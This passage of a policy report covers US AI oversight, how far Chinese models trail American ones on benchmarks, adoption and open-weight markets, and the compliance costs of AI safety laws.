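Some observers think that American developers already need government permission to release a model, whatever the June order says. Hashim and colleagues imply this when they say that a licensing law would formalise current practice. Lawfare, a legal publication, titled its analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing system, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Congress wrote export law mainly to control sales to foreigners, but Anthropic responded by disabling access worldwide, so American customers lost the models too. Anthropic had imposed the earlier limits on Mythos Preview voluntarily.

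Federal testing is not a general approval system. An American company can skip it without breaking any rule, whereas a Chinese company may not launch a public chatbot without a filing number. To stop an American release, officials must find a separate legal power that applies, and the company can then go to court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation.

No American company legally needs permission to release a model, but one that wants federal contracts or foreign customers may be unwise to do so over officials' objections. The pressure is unpredictable because it depends on which government powers happen to apply and on the company's relationship with the White House. Such pressure is arguably worse for developers than a licensing law with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

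### Faster than a law, but not binding

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. The six companies signed the accord on 29 September and are due to have auditors 93 days later, while New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. The NSA can also change its benchmark as models improve, whereas changing a threshold in a statute requires new legislation. Lawmakers can also learn what works from early voluntary practice, as they did with safety frameworks in California.

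The accord's speed is less of an advantage because five of its six signatories, all except xAI, had already promised the Biden White House in 2023 that independent experts would help test their models before release. Microsoft and Amazon made the same promise and haven't signed the new accord. Three years later, the government is still setting dates for companies to hire outside auditors.

Flexibility also lets the government ask for less. The early-access period fell from 90 days to a maximum of 30 before anyone had used it, and a future president could revoke the June order. A company also has the strongest reason to skip a test, and the least reason to care about a morally binding accord, when it is about to run out of money or sees a rival about to release a better model.

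The evidence favours setting the basic duties in law and leaving the details to voluntary work. Congress could make testing compulsory and let specialists choose the tests, since only the tests need to change every few months. Until it does, the federal system will work best with companies that were already fairly careful.

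## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

American companies make the most capable AI models that the public can use. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind, and the American lead has grown since November.

### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure the capability lag by choosing a test and a score, then counting the time between the releases of the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach that score.

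Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, a scale that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored Kimi at 337. Claude had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

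But Moonshot had offered the same model through its own service since 23 October, and the lag is 52 days if counted from that date. By 3 December, when no open-weight model had yet beaten Kimi, the American lead over open models had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better model, and then it drops. China therefore looks closest just after a big Chinese release, when most people write about it.

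The measured gap depends even more on the choice of test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks at a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured. But it trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 34% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses scientific research tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 by 37% to 68% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions.

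Researchers usually deal with this by combining many tests into an index, but they still have to choose which tests to include and how to weight them. Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using the same set of tests for every year, because each benchmark is a product of its era. If every model scores 98% on an old test, the test will show almost no gap between them, however much their abilities differ.

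### The main estimates

The most detailed official estimate comes from CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

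1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

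The single number hides large differences between subjects:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public test) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, private test) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private test) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

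In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But the lag it found still depended on its choice of tests, and would have been shorter with less hacking and more mathematics.

Two weeks earlier, Caixin Global (2026) had reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That figure measures a difference in test scores, so it is compatible with a lag of eight months. If scores rise slowly near the top of a test, a model can be eight months behind and score only three points lower.

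Using its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison is undated but includes models from December 2025. In late May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. This second comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones, but people often quote it as China's lag because most of the best open models are Chinese.

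Even on one index, a gap in points doesn't convert neatly into a lag in months. The average gap between open and closed models was eight points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so eight points would equal about seven months, but the measured lag was four months. The two can differ because the frontier advances in jumps, which can put a closed model many points ahead within weeks.

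A Mozilla report from September also put Chinese open models four months behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, undated | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
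| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open models and the American frontier | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The estimated gap fell from eight months to about three partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much better model than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and partly because the method changed. CAISI uses private tests and gives heavy weight to hacking. Three months probably understates the gap in difficult scientific work, since Kimi's score on HLE-Diamond was 23 points below that of Claude Fable 5.1, the model it supposedly matched.

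### Kimi K3 and what happened next

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model. Four days later, the state newspaper China Daily reported the news in *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026). *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who said the model could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks".

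This was close to the truth on general tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. That index measures current ability, and its tests change more often than those in the Progress Index. Moonshot's own results were weaker than the coverage suggested. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

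Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) asked it to write working attacks for 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

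Those results are preliminary, and the testers didn't use them to estimate the gap in months. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries. Someone planning a cyberattack may therefore find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

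American companies then released several new models, and Artificial Analysis made its tests harder. Kimi K3's score had fallen to 44 by October, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model scored 55 on the same version of the index and ranked fourth. Moonshot's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67% in three months. The new model put Moonshot about as far behind the leader as it had been in July.

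| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best Chinese model | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 4 |
| July | 4 | Kimi K3 (57) | 3 |
| October | 4.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (55) | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | 12 |
| 8 December | 5 | MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) | 18 |

The gap jumped from three points to 12 entirely because of the new version of the index. Artificial Analysis added harder tests of coding and science, and dropped a test of office work on which Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked third. The last two rows both use version 5, so the growth from 12 points to 18 is better evidence of a widening gap. Most of that growth came in November. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor but still came second to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

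The best Chinese score rose by one point in the same six weeks. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the December ranking, credits this to MiniMax M4. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's score has also risen from 46 to 47 since October, so the one-point rise may not reflect progress.

Raschka's figures show the lag at release shrinking from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. MiniMax M4 only equalled K3.1 Pro, so it did little to shorten the lag further. Although the two-year trend has favoured China, the last month has favoured the US, a shift that one strong Chinese release could reverse.

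### What distorts the comparison

**Unreleased models.** Every estimate above uses release dates, but companies have working models before they release them. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview to selected users. If American companies hold models back three months longer than Chinese ones do, the true lag is three months longer than the public one. Outsiders can't measure how long each side holds models back. Chinese companies also have unreleased work. MiniMax is developing M4.1, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

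**Training on test material.** A developer can raise a model's score by training it on a test's questions, either deliberately or unintentionally because the questions were on the web. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis began giving more weight in September to private questions, which now make up 60% of the index. Some results look suspicious. Kimi K3.1 Pro was nine points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the original version of Humanity's Last Exam but is 31 points behind on HLE-Diamond, the refined version.

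A lower score on a private test than on a public one doesn't prove that anyone cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 74% on CAISI's public software test to 44% on the private one, PortBench, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models, whoever makes them.

**Cost and time.** An index usually ranks each model at its highest setting, regardless of cost. In July, Kimi K3 cost Artificial Analysis $0.94 per task, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. By December this price advantage had mostly gone. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $3.68 per task and MiniMax M4 $1.74, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored ten points higher than either. A customer with $2 to spend on a task would therefore see a gap of at least ten points, compared with 18 for a customer with no spending limit. Chinese models can also be slow. In another Artificial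 Analysis test, Kimi K3 took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* excludes the firm's multilingual test from its main index, so a model gets no credit in the index for writing better Chinese. This could understate Chinese models' value to Chinese users, but it probably doesn't explain why American models lead. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its own tests and has no obvious reason to favour American companies. 凤凰网's *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026) reports that the academy ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in December. MiniMax M4, in tenth place, was the only Chinese model in the top ten.

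The institute also found that the software around a model, which lets it use tools and check its work, could change its score by up to 14.5 points. So two honest testers can get quite different results for the same model, and a gap of two or three points on an index means very little.

### Why the lag is this size

Researchers can measure models' scores and release dates, but they mostly have to infer what causes the lag. They can't test how Chinese models would have performed in 2026 if their developers had had more chips or had copied fewer answers from other models.

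**Compute** is the explanation for the gap with the best evidence. The US has far more than China, and 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek by the end of 2026. MiniMax's training results also suggest that more chips would have helped. The company used a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as for the main training run, and 有机大橘子 reports that the gains showed no sign of levelling off. MiniMax wants to raise that fraction to half.

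Compute can't fully explain the gap, or DeepSeek would be much further behind. 有机大橘子 also cites Anthropic's statement that most of its Claude training runs in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state safety laws. A well-funded Chinese company could probably manage a run of that size, but it would have more trouble running the thousands of experiments that come before it and serving millions of customers afterwards.

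American companies may also be getting more help from their own models. The share of Anthropic's model development that Claude led under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to 虎嗅网. OpenAI's researchers each ran AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per day in October, up from half a day in May. 虎嗅网 describes this as the start of a self-reinforcing lead. That is possible, but experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached only 1.68 times their 2025 level, so the large increase in agent time has led to a fairly modest increase in research.

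**Talent** does more to explain why the lag is short than why it exists. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found that over half the researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers had studied and worked only in China. According to Stanford's index, 41% of top AI papers come from China. A general shortage of good researchers is therefore an unlikely reason for the lag. China could still be short of people who have run the very largest training projects, since most of those have been American.

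**Published methods** help followers more than leaders. Moonshot based the design of its Kimi K2 model on one DeepSeek had published, which saved it much trial and error. American companies can read the same papers but publish fewer of their own best methods. Published methods would let Chinese companies keep pace with one another and catch up quickly on anything public, but they don't explain why the gap grew in November.

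**Distillation**, or training on another model's answers, is the most disputed cause. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek has said that R1 didn't learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though some of its training data came from the web, which contains plenty of AI-written text.

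If Anthropic's account is right, large-scale copying took place, but how much it improved the Chinese models is unknown. A model could learn a lot about writing code or using tools from sixteen million exchanges, but only Moonshot and its competitors could test how their models would score without training on them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. This makes sense because public versions of American models have safeguards against writing attacks, which would leave few such answers to copy. But three months later, K3.1 Pro raised Kimi's score on another hacking test from 58% to 95%. Moonshot either found a way to get those answers or, more likely, trained the model to hack without them.

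American companies are now making their models' outputs harder to copy. If distillation accounts for much of Chinese models' progress, those released in 2027 should fall further behind even if their developers get more chips.

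## Adoption, open models and markets

American companies have the more capable models, but China's plans focus mostly on spreading the use of AI. Chinese developers lead in downloads of open-weight models and in traffic on at least one large platform, and Chinese factories install far more robots than American ones. American developers earn far more money. It is unclear which country has a larger share of its people and firms using AI, because the two countries' surveys cover different groups and define use differently.

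### How many people and firms use AI

| Group | Date | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in China | December 2025 | Users of generative AI | 42.8% |
| People in China | June 2026 | Users of generative AI | Over 50% |
| American adults | November 2025 | Use of generative AI outside work | 50% |
| American workers | November 2025 | Use of generative AI at work | 41% |
| Larger Chinese manufacturers | June 2026 | Adoption of AI | Over 30% |
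| American firms | December 2025 to May 2026 | Use of AI in any business function | 17–20% |

The Chinese figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that reports twice a year. In December 2025 it counted 602 million users, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). That is 42.8% of 1.4 billion, so the rate covers China's whole population, including children. The American figures for individuals cover only adults. They come from the Real-Time Population Survey, as given in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

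This difference undermines a popular comparison in which the newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026) put the US ahead of China by 54.6% to 42.8%. The American number matches the August 2025 result of the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers people aged 18 to 64. China has roughly 860 million people aged 16 to 59, and if all 602 million users belonged to that group, its rate would be 70%. The real rate for working-age Chinese people is probably between 43% and 70%, so either country could be ahead.

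Microsoft's estimates of AI use rely heavily on data from its own products. It estimated that 33% of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That figure ranked the US 21st in the world and was far below the survey results. Microsoft's method is probably even less accurate in China, where most people use Chinese apps.

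The table's 17–20% for US firms is from the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau runs a nationally representative survey of firms every two weeks. Most American firms are small, and small firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The 32% is the fairer comparison with the Chinese figure, which leaves out small manufacturers, and the two are about the same.

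The wording of a survey question can change the measured rate of AI adoption as much as real growth does. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms had used AI in mid-2025. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the rate had been growing by 68% a year before the change. At that pace it would have reached about 12% by December, but the rate measured with the new question was 18%.

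Some Chinese figures probably have a similar problem. China's planning agency has cited data from IDC, a market research company, showing that industrial use of AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year. The jump is hard to believe without a change in what IDC counted, and 47.5% doesn't fit well with the figure of just over 30% for larger manufacturers in June 2026.

The AI Plus target of 70% by 2027 has no published formula, so how close China is to meeting it depends on the measure used. The share of Chinese people using generative AI rose by at least seven percentage points in the first half of 2026. If that pace continues, it will pass 70% around the end of 2027. Manufacturers would have to more than double their adoption rate in 18 months to reach 70%. The surveys also provide little information on how much people use AI. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate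 Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions, but only 36% use it for work summaries, minutes or presentations.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A developer that publishes its weights gets worldwide distribution for almost nothing. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosts the files, and customers run the model on their own hardware. This especially suits Chinese developers because they are short of chips, and foreign cloud companies can serve their models on Nvidia hardware that the developers couldn't buy. A bank in Frankfurt that would never send its data to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers.

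Outsiders also improve the models. Programmers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to better models, which lead to wider use. The loop is probably weaker than it sounds, because when somebody else runs the model, the developer doesn't see what users ask or where the model fails. It learns only from what people choose to share, so it learns less per user than OpenAI does from ChatGPT.

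Beijing encourages open release, but it had promoted open-source software for years before most of these companies published their best models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* dates the change to between February and July 2025, when Baidu and Moonshot moved away from mainly closed models. DeepSeek had just become famous worldwide by publishing R1. Its rivals presumably wanted the same attention from customers, investors and recruits, which explains the timing better than government policy does.

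The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that any cloud company can then sell the same model and undercut its maker. Alibaba can tolerate this because it sells cloud computing itself, while Moonshot depends more on selling access to its models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after it began offering the model through its own service, so it had little time to sell access without competition.

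Foreign developers now rely heavily on Chinese models. A South Korean think tank examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports that 49.3% were built on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones. The American share was 79.5% in 2023. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that Americans released in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations of Chinese ones. Many of these adaptations came from Nvidia and AMD, which convert models to run well on their own chips.

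### What downloads and tokens leave out

China's share of downloads depends on which models are in the count:

| Count | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford researchers, all downloads on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, all downloads | Year to spring 2026 | 41% | Lower than China |
| Lambert and Brand, about 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

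The Stanford figures are from The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. Hugging Face (2026) notes that about half of all downloads on its site are of models with no clear home country. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes most of these by tracking only prominent language models. It counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones, and finds that China overtook the US in July 2025.

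Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. A programmer's automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers adds one. As a result, among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The totals exclude downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

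Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese lead, with 942 million downloads, many of them of its smaller models. Chinese models do less well in some of the larger sizes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model with between 100 billion and 250 billion parameters. DeepSeek's R1 is the most downloaded of the very largest models.

Usage data measure which models people run, whether or not they downloaded them. The best public source is OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model handles. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of its nine most-used models were Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that these six handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the platform's traffic, while the three American models in the top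 nine handled 19 trillion. One DeepSeek model accounted for 31% of all traffic. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though. They can switch models easily, so they may be more sensitive to price than most developers. The platform's figures also exclude ChatGPT and other consumer apps, models that companies run on their own servers, and everything customers buy directly from a developer or a large cloud company. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models handled only about a third of AI requests in June, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙, 2026).

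Tokens are also a poor measure of how much work a model does. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that accounts behaving like AI agents sent 79% of tokens in November, up from 19% a year before. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. One agent fixing a bug with a cheap model can therefore add more tokens to the total than hundreds of people asking questions.

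### Prices, revenue and foreign customers

Chinese developers get most of the traffic on OpenRouter but a much smaller share of the spending. In late November, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token，中国厂商包揽开源模型超八成用量* (2026) puts the Chinese share of open-weight traffic at 83%. Closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, so customers were paying about ten times as much per token for them as for open ones.

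List prices show a similar gap, though its size depends on which models are compared. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5, its most expensive model, and $5 for Haiku 4.5, which is older and smaller. A lower price per token also doesn't always make a task cheaper, because some models use many more tokens to do the same job. By December, the best Chinese models cost more per task than an OpenAI model that scored higher.

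Many companies now send simple tasks to a cheap model and pay for an expensive one only when needed. The bank UBS found in June that about 60% of businesses were limiting their spending on AI. This cost-cutting has helped Chinese developers win customers, but often for the work that pays least. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of OpenRouter customers' spending on software implementation, the task they spend most on. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, so Chinese models can sell for demanding work too.

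The gap in total revenue is much wider. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI companies, even though neither sells its models in China. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on foreign customers. When MiniMax prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, it reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, with over 70% from outside mainland China. Most of that came from consumer apps, including the chatbot Talkie.

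Investors are still willing to pay for growth at Chinese AI companies, which raised about 250 billion yuan ($37 billion) in the first half of 2026, almost twice as much as in all of 2025. That is a lot for companies with small revenues, but Amazon alone planned to spend over five times as much in 2026.

### Robots and other machines

China's advantage is clearest in physical uses of AI. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, or 54% of the world total, and about 34,000 in the US. China's larger manufacturing sector explains only part of this gap. China produces a little under 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, so its share of new robots was nearly twice its share of manufacturing. Chinese companies made more than half of the robots installed in China that year.

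Most industrial robots use little AI. A welding arm in a car factory repeats movements that engineers have programmed, thousands of times a day. The number of robots is therefore better evidence of where China could use AI than of how much it uses now. Factories with robots already have the engineers, sensors and maintenance contracts that smarter machines will need. A company designing a robot in Shenzhen can get motors, batteries and gears from nearby suppliers within days, which lets it test and change designs quickly.

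Investors and officials are backing robotics heavily, and it received 38% of Chinese venture capital for AI in 2025. Chinese companies had more than 400 humanoid robot products in the first half of 2026 and expected to make over 100,000 humanoids that year. Xinhua reports that robots have begun work in factories, restaurants and emergency rescue. However, production figures don't show how many humanoids do useful work, because they count robots that dance at trade fairs as well as those that unload lorries.

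### Does adoption matter more than the best model?

Some economists and historians classify AI as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use but take a long time to use well. Electricity is the usual example. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but many put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

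In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws on this kind of history to argue that a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if another country leads in inventing it. Germany had the best chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the US became the leading industrial power. In Ding's account, this was because the US trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who took new machine tools into one industry after another. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months in models hardly matters, because a steel company, for example, might need five years to reorganise its work around AI.

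This doesn't mean China will win. Ding himself has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at developing them. Publishing weights also helps China's competitors, because a factory in Ohio can run Qwen for free and keep all the productivity gains. China may get political influence in return. The Strategist warns Australia that China could export AI with political control built in. The risk is greater with services that Chinese companies run themselves, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it.

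The historical argument may also fail for AI because a better AI model can help with AI research, whereas a better electric motor didn't help much in designing the next one. Suppose American developers are four months ahead and AI doubles the speed of their research. If Chinese developers get the same boost when their own models reach that level, they will stay four months behind, though each month will bring twice as much progress. If they don't get it, perhaps because they lack the chips to run enough experiments, after a year the gap will equal 16 months of progress at the old speed. A lead like that could outweigh slow adoption, especially if the better models also helped firms to reorganise.

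So far AI has only modestly increased the number of experiments that OpenAI's researchers run, and it isn't clear how much faster their models improved as a result. Adoption therefore looks like the better guide to economic growth over the next decade, and neither country clearly leads in it outside robotics. Military and intelligence uses are different, because an agency that wants to break into foreign networks needs only one very good model and a few people who know how to use it.

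## Whether safety requirements have slowed developers

No public evidence shows that a safety law has delayed an American frontier model. In the summer of 2026, federal officials kept two models from most customers, one for 13 days and the other for 19, but they didn't use a safety law. A developer imposed the longest known delay on itself. All this evidence is recent, since California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

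### Four ways a rule can cost time

A safety requirement can add paperwork, make a developer wait for tests, force changes to a model, or stop work altogether. Paperwork usually causes the least delay because lawyers and policy staff can do it while engineers keep training models. A pause causes the most delay, especially if it covers training as well as release.

| Rule | Paperwork | Testing before release | Changes to the model | Ban or pause |
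|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Yes | If the developer's framework promises it | If the framework promises them | No |
| June 2026 federal order | Some | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Voluntary | No |
| September 2026 accord | Yes, voluntary | Left to the companies | Left to the companies | No |
| US export controls | Licence applications | No | Officials can seek them before lifting controls | Yes |
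| EU duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, by the developer | If needed to reduce serious risks | Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |
| China's filing rules | Yes | Yes | If the model fails | Yes, for public services |

Illinois's law is too new for there to be evidence on whether it has slowed developers. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have been more likely to cause delays because some of its duties applied before training began. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says California's current law focuses on the deployment stage, so a developer can do most of the paperwork while the model trains.

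### What compliance costs

Neither California nor New York seems to have published an estimate of what its law costs a developer. The closest official American figure is for a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's executive order but never brought into force. It would have required companies training the largest models to report to the department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025).

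Industry groups called that estimate much too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and they estimated that the first year would take 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He doesn't treat these answers as definitive, and the chatbots had no records of real compliance work. The chief executive of a payments company suggested compliance would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

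Even the highest of these figures is small next to the cost of a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run at $41 million and cites a forecast of about $1 billion for models trained in 2024. The payments executive's top estimate is 2% of the GPT-4 figure and less than 0.1% of the forecast. SB 53 requires more work than the federal rule would have, but at ten times that estimate, compliance would cost about $8 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue for a company just reaching the law's $500 million threshold.

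European estimates of compliance costs look more alarming, but they don't cover the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% comes from researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. They considered a "high-risk" product, such as software for screening job applicants, that cost about €170,000 to develop, and a company that had none of the required procedures in place. The same percentage of a billion-dollar training run would be $170 million, but the estimate can't be scaled up that way because the law's paperwork doesn't grow in proportion to compute.

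Computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI analysis that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites. A rule that left chips idle would therefore cost companies much more than one that only added legal work.

Estimates of paperwork also leave out the time of scarce engineers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before Claude Fable 5 launched, the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against hacking. Those people could have been improving the model. Anthropic did this without a legal order, but a law requiring strong safeguards would take up engineers' time in the same way at companies that now spend less on safeguards.

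### Release dates and known delays

Release dates show no slowdown after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic released three of its large Opus models in 2025, in May, August and November. By the second week of June 2026, it had released three more and then Fable 5. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 public on 9 July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

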